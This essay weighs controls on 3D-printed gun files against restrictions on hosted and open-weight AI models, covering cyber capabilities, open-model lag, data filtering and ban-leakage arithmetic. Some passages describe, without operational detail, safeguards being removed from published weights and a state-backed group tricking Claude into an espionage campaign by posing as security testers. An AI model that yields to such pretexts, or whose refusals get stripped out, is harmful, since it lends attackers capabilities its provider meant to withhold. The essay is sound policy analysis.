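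The doctrine on publishing code fits hosted models less well. The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access to two models whose weights the company had never published. EFF, which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, nonetheless invoked the principle that code is speech and argued that people need access to such tools to express themselves. Its complaint that the government singled out one company without clear standards seems stronger, since it would matter even if weights are not speech. Whether a model's answers are speech is also unresolved. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call them speech, and the case then settled.

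Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and asked which facts would make the best test case. Under the reasoning in *Corley* and the New Jersey ruling, a research group that publishes weights for other scientists to examine would probably have a better case than a company that sells a model's answers.

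### Gun-file laws abroad

Some countries have fewer constitutional obstacles to banning the files themselves. In New South Wales, Australia, possessing a digital blueprint for printing or milling a gun without authorisation can bring up to 14 years in prison under section 51F of the Firearms Act 1996. Canada amended its Criminal Code in 2023 to criminalise possessing such files in order to make or traffic guns. Canada's constitution protects free expression but expressly allows reasonable limits on it.

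A possession offence lets police act when they find the file on someone's computer, even if they find no gun. The Canadian version also requires them to prove a purpose, which better protects researchers and journalists who have a copy. Neither law can make an American website take a file down, so people in both countries may still be able to download files that their own law forbids them to keep.

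## Control over hosted and open-weight AI models

The third premise of the argument from printed guns is that dangerous AI capabilities share the features that made gun files hard to suppress. This premise fits published weights much better than hosted models, whose users never receive a file. But restricting a hosted model achieves little once an open-weight model can do the same things, so whether the premise holds also depends on how quickly open models match hosted ones.

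### What the provider of a hosted model controls

The provider of a hosted model decides who may open an account and how much proof of identity to ask for. It can limit a dangerous ability to customers it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Classifiers can check both requests and answers, backing up the refusals trained into the model. The provider can later search its records for patterns that no single request reveals, and close the accounts involved. If these measures fail, it can withdraw the model.

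Defense Distributed can turn away a customer from New Jersey, but it can't see what people print after it sends them a file.

The best hosted models now have strong hacking abilities that their safeguards need to block. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The test therefore shows what the models can do without safeguards, but not how well the safeguards work.

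Providers have difficulty telling attackers from defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that many cyber capabilities are inherently dual-use, so companies also have to weigh the benefits to defenders. Filters strict enough to hinder a thief attacking a website also frustrate an engineer testing it for her employer. Providers can avoid part of this problem by vetting customers instead of judging their questions, but a small charity with an old website is unlikely to be on a list of approved defenders.

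Vetting and bans also depend on the provider knowing who its customers are. Businesses usually reach a hosted model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests, and some people resell this access illegally. The provider then sees the reseller's account but may know nothing about the people using it. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named illegal resellers and open models as two sources of cheap AI for attackers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Resale weakens the provider's control, but the reseller's customers still depend on the provider, which can tighten its filters or withdraw the model for everyone.

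### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses all these controls except the trained refusals, which AISI notes are often easy to reverse. Training a model to refuse mostly changes how it uses its knowledge and erases little of that knowledge. Most users don't need to remove the refusals themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already offers thousands of versions with their safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds appeared after OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025.

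Some open models hardly need altering to be misused. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, didn't stop it from helping with exploits or offensive operations. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests. On ExploitBench, the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open model but far worse than the leading US models, which averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

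A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so the important decision is whether to release them. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing and trained a version to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues complain that developers have no shared standard for this decision, so outsiders have to trust each developer's own assessment.

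### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about biological weapons would be hard to modify to give advice on them.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some were trained on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove the dangerous biology. The researchers first searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training.

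The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and performed about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about such threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models protected by earlier methods.

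The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps less against people who already have the right papers than against those who don't know what to look for.

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills in October 2026, when it prepared to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the model's general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

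Unusually, Moonshot also tested the model with and without the cuts. The test gave the model the source code of real programs with recently disclosed flaws, a short hint and three attempts to take control of each program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the release version solved 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent, and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

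Differences in training and subject matter help explain why the two results diverge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, whereas K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to the announcement on Kimi's website, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. Much of the dangerous knowledge about biological weapons consists of specialised facts, which a filter can find. Hacking draws on the same understanding of programs that a model needs to fix them, and a company can hardly remove that from a programming assistant. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, though nobody seems to have published a test of a leading model whose security data was heavily filtered from the start of training.

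Moonshot justifies the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a sensible test of whether one release makes things worse. But it only requires closed models to reach an ability first, and doesn't limit how capable open models become. If every open developer follows it, open models can become as dangerous as closed ones have been, only a few months later.

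Other methods are meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model or make its safeguards harder to remove. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against determined users, but think it is too early to give up on this approach.

### How far open models trail

A restriction on a hosted model can delay access to its abilities for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag on a general index of ability. For each open model, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, so an estimate depends partly on its date. Most of the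 major releases he lists since 2024 were between two and six months behind at launch.

Other general measures show similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months from January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

The gap in hacking ability, which is more relevant here, has been somewhat larger. In an October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The newest result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. The Chinese model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than the institute's older ones. Anthropic released Mythos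 5 on 9 June, so an open model matched it just under five months later. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, and it thinks the gap has broadly held while both kinds of model improved.

By this rough estimate, the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have kept this level of hacking ability from the public until about 4 November if the government had never lifted it. It would also have kept Mythos from many defenders for the same five months.

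The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on, as on public ones. The post warns that some testers may have used open models hosted by outside companies that ran them badly, which would exaggerate the difference. AISI likewise thinks its July tests slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

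Raschka also counts from the date a closed model becomes public, but laboratories may have had the same ability in private for some time before that. A company that shares a new model with defenders before selling it therefore gives them more time than these figures suggest.

The head start is valuable only if defenders use it. They can find and repair flaws in common software, but a repair can itself help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Five months is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, but probably not enough for a hospital's old equipment. It helps even less with a pathogen, since nobody can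 send the public an update against one, so protection depends more on controls such as DNA screening.

### What attackers have done

For several years there was more concern about AI misuse than documented evidence of it, but by late 2026 there was good evidence of misuse in cyberattacks. The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs written for security testing that let a model carry out an attack step by step. Attackers reportedly used one against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use that framework.

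The NCSC reports an alarming number of attacks but is fairly calm about their quality. According to Martin, the agency found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The tools do make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier. It thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

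Attackers like open models partly because they cost less to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but at that price an attacker looking for any careless organisation can afford many failed attempts.

The NCSC didn't say how many attacks there were, or how many relied on open models and how many on resold access. Earlier that month, the agency said in its annual report that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, because criminals can attack more often using old weaknesses.

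Hosted models have also been misused. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group, which had persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests. Claude's trained refusals failed, but Anthropic noticed the activity in its records, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services and so benefits from alarm about attacks, adds that suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026.

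The Anthropic case also suggests that public reports tend to understate the share of misuse that involves open models. A provider can discover and report misuse of its own hosted model, but the developer of an open model gets no record when someone runs it privately. Police similarly undercounted ghost guns because officers didn't recognise some of them.

### Few can train a model, but one release is enough

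One competent person with a computer can design a gun file, but leading AI models come from a few companies that a government can find and that chip controls may slow down. This weakens the third premise, because regulators can act before a model's file exists.

But a single company in any country can undo the others' restraint by publishing an equivalent model. The strongest open model in December 2026 was Chinese, so a US government order would not directly bind its developer. According to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that chip controls had not stopped the company from building a strong model.

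The largest open models are also harder to use than a gun file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most users must therefore rent computers or pay another company to run the model, and those providers can check their customers' accounts. But a well-funded criminal group can buy its own machines, and smaller open models need far less memory.

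In other ways, a published model is more worrying than a gun file, which only helps someone make a gun. A capable open model can help someone write attack code, forge messages or plan laboratory work, so its developer has many more dangers to test for. This range of uses also makes a strict rule on models more burdensome than one on gun files.

Models also become outdated in a way that guns don't. A well-made pistol design will be as deadly in ten years as it is now. An open model becomes less able to exploit today's software as people fix the flaws, and its owner will eventually face defenders with much better models. This is a reason to be less worried about openly releasing models that can hack, as long as defences do improve, but it is little reassurance about the risks from biology.

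### The case for publishing weights

Open models give their users independence from the provider. According to AISI, an organisation can run an open model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or discontinue it. Researchers can also study the model's internals, which AISI does for some of its own safety work. When Anthropic's customers lost access to both of its new models on the evening of 12 June, a downloaded model would have kept working.

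Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives some attractive examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a cassava plant by photographing a leaf with a phone, even without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

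None of these examples needs a model that can break into computers, so they are a better argument against restricting all open models than against restricting the most capable ones. For dangerous abilities, Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. Hugging Face has used an open model defensively, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. How much the benefit to defenders offsets the help to attackers depends on whether defenders act on what the model finds.

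### What governments do about open weights

The US government has mostly favoured open weights. The Biden administration's export control on closed weights exempted published ones, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models for their strategic value. Mozilla writes that in the summer of 2026 Washington "debated a ban and declined it". The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing new models covers closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

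The European Union's AI Act covers both hosted and open-weight models. It exempts developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, advises developers to take core safety measures before any release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code puts more weight on safeguards before publication and on warning the people who will build on the model when the model is open, because developers can't monitor it after release. The French company Mistral, known for open models, reportedly agreed to follow the code.

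China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities. Britain had no specific rules on open weights when they wrote in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, 64 signatories, which did not include the United States or Britain, endorsed open-source AI for the public good without addressing the most advanced models.

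A national ban on publishing advanced weights would not stop releases from other countries. Raschka found that in early December 2026 the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If the United States alone had banned such releases then, American developers would have had to stop publishing, but anyone could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model.

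## What a ban achieves when some people evade it

People could get around a US ban on advanced open-weight models, as they got around the order against the Liberator files. But some bans reduce harm, postpone it or help the police even though they don't stop everyone. The fourth premise of the argument from printed guns, that a ban is not worth its drawbacks if determined people can evade it, is therefore true of only some bans.

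### Prevention, deterrence, delay and prosecution

Leakage is the share of would-be misuse that goes ahead despite a restriction. How much it matters depends on what the government wants the restriction to do.

If a ban is meant to prevent misuse, it fails to the extent that people who want to misuse the technology still can. The June 2026 order prevented misuse of Fable 5 almost completely while it lasted, because customers had no copy to run. The State Department's letter prevented very little misuse of the Liberator.

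A ban deters people who could evade it but decide it isn't worth the trouble or risk. They are hard to count, because a teenager who loses interest in printing a pistol never appears in a police record. People who carry on sometimes do appear, so a ban that works mainly by deterrence can look less effective than it is. The fourth premise covers only determined people, so it leaves out everyone a ban would deter.

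When a ban is meant to delay access, a leakage figure is of little use without a date. If everyone who wants a dangerous ability gets it within a year, leakage is total by the end of that year. The ban may still have been worthwhile if people used the time to repair software or prepare hospitals. Otherwise, it only postponed the harm.

A ban can also make prosecution easier, as the New South Wales offence of possessing a gun file does. Such a law works partly by allowing charges against people who break it, provided that the police hear about the breach. But prosecutors often have enough laws already. In November 2021 investigators searched the basement of a convicted felon in Wisconsin and found 3D printers, printed frames and a working plastic pistol that an airport metal detector missed. ATF calls it the first documented police seizure of a printed gun of that kind. The man received 46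 months in prison for having a gun as a felon and for having an unregistered weapon, and neither charge depended on a ban on printers or files.

### Recoveries before and after the gun-kit rule

ATF's rule on gun kits, which took effect on 24 August 2022, is the best American test of a partial control on homemade guns. The rule left kits legal but was meant to keep them from people who would fail a background check and to make the finished guns traceable. It also required licensed dealers to put a serial number on any privately made gun they took into stock, as ATF explains.

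The number of suspected privately made firearms that police sent for tracing more than doubled in 2021 and rose another 41 per cent in 2022, to 27,232. In 2023, the first full year under the rule, the number rose by only 1 per cent.

The number of guns that the rule targeted probably fell in 2023, even though the total stayed level. ATF includes conversion devices in its count, and those roughly doubled, from 2,924 to 5,816. Without them, the total fell from about 24,300 to about 21,700, or 11 per cent. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because ATF's tables give different figures for how many of the recovered weapons were conversion devices. The real fall may also have been larger, since police were still getting better at recognising and reporting these guns.

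A steep rise that levels off soon after a federal rule takes effect is consistent with the rule working, but by January 2025 at least 17 states and the District of Columbia also had their own laws on privately made firearms. Recoveries of guns made from kits sold by the company Polymer80 fell by 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and Everytown credits lawsuits, regulators, and state and local measures as well as federal ones. Some customers may have switched to other brands, so recoveries of kit guns in general may have fallen less.

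New York City police seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August in 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 in 2026, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). A police spokesperson attributed the decline since 2024 to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and makers, and 2022 and 2025 laws restricting shipments into the city.

Crime was falling too, which may have reduced seizures of every kind of gun. In *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) notes that police sent slightly fewer guns for tracing in both 2024 and 2025, and suspects this is partly because Americans have bought fewer guns each year since 2020. But the national decline in guns sent for tracing was too small to explain much of a 43 per cent fall in one company's products.

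A better test would compare states that already had strict laws with states that had none, where the federal rule should have made more difference. ATF's state totals are of little use for this because they combine 2022 and 2023, and the rule was not in force for the first eight months of 2022. The rule probably helped stop the growth in homemade guns, but these figures can't show how much it helped.

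### Where the customers went

Some people who would have bought a kit seem to have turned to printing. Everytown reports that police are finding more printed guns even as they recover fewer guns overall, and the New York police have also seen an increase. ATF's tracing system had no proper way to record printed guns until August 2024, so part of any later rise in its figures will come from better records.

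3D-printed guns don't seem to have replaced guns made from kits one for one, at least in New York. The city's figures include both, and the total for roughly the first seven months of 2026 was about a third lower than in 2024. But it was 18 per cent higher than in 2025, so the substitution may be taking time.

Others probably bought an ordinary gun. Privately made firearms were only 4 per cent of the crime guns that police traced between 2017 and 2023 (Everytown, 2026), so a buyer who couldn't get a kit had plenty of alternatives. A fall in ghost guns therefore doesn't prove that there were fewer shootings.

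Even then, the switch to an ordinary gun may help the police, because such a gun usually has a serial number. ATF's tracing centre starts with the manufacturer and follows the records to the last known shop customer. Knighton (2026), in *What People Need to Understand About ATF's New Tracing Factsheet*, objects that the gun may have changed hands since, and that only one of the agency's four showcase examples led to an arrest. These are fair reasons not to treat a trace as a solved case. Still, Asher calculates that more than 80 per cent of traces now identify a source, whereas a gun without a serial number almost never leads to a buyer.

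The same 2022 rule made dealers keep their sales records indefinitely. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, a 2026 legal alert, says ATF now proposes a limit of 20 or 30 years. That would probably hinder investigators little, because police recover half of traced crime guns within three years of their first retail sale.

### The rule's uncertain future

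The kit rule remains in force for most sellers. *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) dealt only with ATF's powers under the Gun Control Act and left the constitutional questions open. Judge O'Connor's August 2026 order against the rule covers four Defense Distributed products, and Everytown's lawyers expect an appeal, according to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

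The administration has also seemed unsure whether to replace the frames and receivers rule. In April 2026 the gun-rights site AmmoLand reported that no new rule was coming (*ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place*), then reported that one was coming (*DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming*). The Justice Department was still defending the existing rule in August.

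Some people can avoid the rule because of how ATF applies it. Stempel reports that the agency treats an unfinished receiver for an AR-15-type rifle as a firearm only if the seller includes the tools or guides for finishing it, although customers can buy those separately. California and Giffords sued over this alleged loophole and lost because they couldn't show that it had harmed them. The court did not decide whether ATF's reading was right.

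### Methamphetamine in 1995

The effect of a chemical control is easier to measure when the control starts suddenly. In the mid-1990s, American makers of methamphetamine relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also found in ordinary medicines. In 1995 the federal government tightened its rules on ephedrine and shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the chemicals used by illegal laboratories nationwide.

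*The War on Drugs*, a 2009 study by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, found a large effect. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, drug treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially.

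This is stronger evidence than the gun figures because several separate measures all changed sharply just after the government acted. A control can achieve something even if suppliers eventually get around it, since many people stayed out of hospital in the meantime. But this one did not permanently reduce methamphetamine use.

The study supports controls on physical supplies more than bans on files. Illegal laboratories needed months to replace two large chemical suppliers, but someone who loses access to a gun file may need only minutes to find another copy. Gun kits and synthetic DNA are more like the chemicals, though few markets depend so heavily on two companies.

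### One success or many

The same rate of evasion can be tolerable for one kind of harm and disastrous for another. Suppose that each attempt at a harmful act has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that a ban stops 90 per cent of attempts. The ban cuts the expected number of successes tenfold regardless of the number of attempts, but its effect on the chance of at least one success depends on how many people try.

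If *n* attempts go ahead and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 per cent and there are 1,000 attempts without a ban, that chance is practically 100 per cent. The ban leaves 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is still 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

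| Attempts without the ban | Expected successes, without and with the ban | Chance of at least one, without the ban | Chance of at least one, with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 and 0.01 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 and 0.1 | 63% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 and 1 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100 and 10 | Almost 100% | Over 99.99% |

Each ordinary shooting has its own victims, so the expected harm grows with the expected number of shootings. Cutting that number from ten to one is a great achievement, even if one shooting is still likely. A pandemic is different because the first successful attack could spread around the world and do most of the damage, so preventing the second and third is worth much less than preventing the first.

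A ban still helps prevent a pandemic if 1,000 people might try to start one. It lowers the chance from near certainty to 63 per cent, which is a bigger absolute improvement than a drop from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent. But a 63 per cent chance is still terrible, and a government would be making a serious mistake if it relied on the ban alone. With 10,000 attempts, the ban hardly changes the chance at all.

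The ban would still delay the first success. If 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over a year, the average wait for the first success is about five weeks without the ban and about a year with it. With only ten attempts a year, the ban raises the average wait from ten years to a hundred.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, so that one person's success or failure is unrelated to anyone else's. But many attackers may use the same method. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the method works either for everybody or for nobody, and that the chance it works is 1 per cent. The chance of at least one success is then 1 per cent whether ten people try or a thousand, so stopping 90 per cent of them doesn't change it. Imitators may also be encouraged by a success or learn from it, which would make later attempts more dangerous.

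The calculation also assumes that the people the ban stops are as capable as those it misses, which is probably too optimistic. If 900 of the 1,000 are amateurs who each have a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and the other 100 are experts who each have a 5.5 per cent chance, the average is still 1 per cent. A ban that stops every amateur but no experts prevents 90 per cent of the attempts but reduces the expected successes only from 10 to 5.5. The chance of at least one success remains above 99 per cent.

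### What everyone else pays

Much of the burden of a ban falls on lawful users, while people who evade it may bear very little. Schmitt (2026), a Republican senator who helped lead a lawsuit against the kit rule as Missouri's attorney general, complains that it severely burdened hobbyist gunsmiths and failed to give owners clear notice of what was legal. For a hobbyist who can pass a background check, the check is a modest burden, and not knowing whether a half-finished piece of metal counts as a gun is a more serious one. The methamphetamine controls affected a much larger group, because since 2006 Americans with a blocked nose have had to show identification to buy medicines containing pseudoephedrine.

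Restricting AI can also do harm that restricting guns usually doesn't, because defenders may need the same tool to stop attacks. Suppose that 1,000 attacks on software each have a 1 per cent chance of success, and a ban halves the number of attacks. If defenders lose the tool too, and each remaining attack becomes twice as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes is still ten, so the ban imposes its burdens without any benefit. If the success rate more than doubles, the ban increases the expected number of successful attacks. A rule that keeps the tool available to defenders can avoid this, but only if it covers the small organisations that most need help as well as the large ones that officials already know.

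Reducing leakage also tends to become more burdensome as leakage approaches zero. The first steps may involve only a few licensed sellers or AI providers. Stopping the remaining evaders could mean monitoring what people print at home or run on their own computers, and false alarms in printers suggest that this could affect many innocent people. Someone who supports a ban with 10 per cent leakage can therefore reasonably oppose the surveillance needed to reduce leakage to 1 per cent.

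The risk of concentrated power, Jeremy Howard's main fear, is harder to estimate. Evasion weakens the monopoly of the approved companies and agencies, but it mostly benefits people willing to break the law. The danger also grows with time, as those with access use it to protect their position. A restriction set to expire after a few months is much easier to defend on this point than a permanent one, provided it does expire.

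### How much harm would justify a ban

Whether a ban is worth its cost depends on how much harm each successful attempt would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ban costs society $100 million a year, stops 90 per cent of attempts and leaves the success rate of the rest at 1 per cent. The table shows how much harm each success must do for the ban to break even, first for acts whose damage adds up and then for a catastrophe where only the first success in the year matters.

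| Attempts a year without the ban | Break-even harm if every success counts | Break-even harm if only the first counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.1 billion each | $1.2 billion |
| 100 | $111 million each | $186 million |
| 1,000 | $11 million each | $273 million |
| 10,000 | $1.1 million each | $2.3 trillion |

If each attacker adds to the total damage, a ban is more valuable when there are more attackers. American agencies usually value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a ban that prevents nine killings a year would roughly justify its $100 million cost. The gain would be smaller if some of the killers used another weapon, as they easily could in the United States.

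When only the first success matters, the ban is most worthwhile at around 250 attempts, which falls between two rows of the table. There it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from about 92 per cent to 22 per cent, the largest reduction for any number of attempts, and it breaks even if a catastrophe would do roughly $140 million of harm. With only ten attempts, the ban is still worthwhile if the harm is great enough. By the same valuation, a pandemic that killed a million people would do more than $10 trillion of harm, far above every figure in the table. But the $2.3 trillion figure deserves little trust, because it depends on a ban changing the yearly chance of disaster by less than one part in 20,000, and nobody can estimate success rates or numbers of attackers that precisely.

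The timing of a restriction on AI therefore matters. If few people can attempt an attack without a model's help, but thousands could with it, withholding the model may keep attempts rare enough for other safeguards to work. Once an equivalent open model is available, banning the original reduces attempts very little and still burdens lawful users.

For software, a short restriction may be worthwhile if defenders get the tool first and fix the most important flaws before open models catch up. The same delay achieves much less if defenders can't use the tool either.

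Defenders against biological threats have fewer ways to use a short delay. They could stockpile protective equipment, improve ventilation and require DNA suppliers to check their orders, but those measures take longer than most software updates, as the slow progress of DNA screening in Washington suggests. A six-month restriction on a model that helps people make pathogens might therefore end before any of them was finished.
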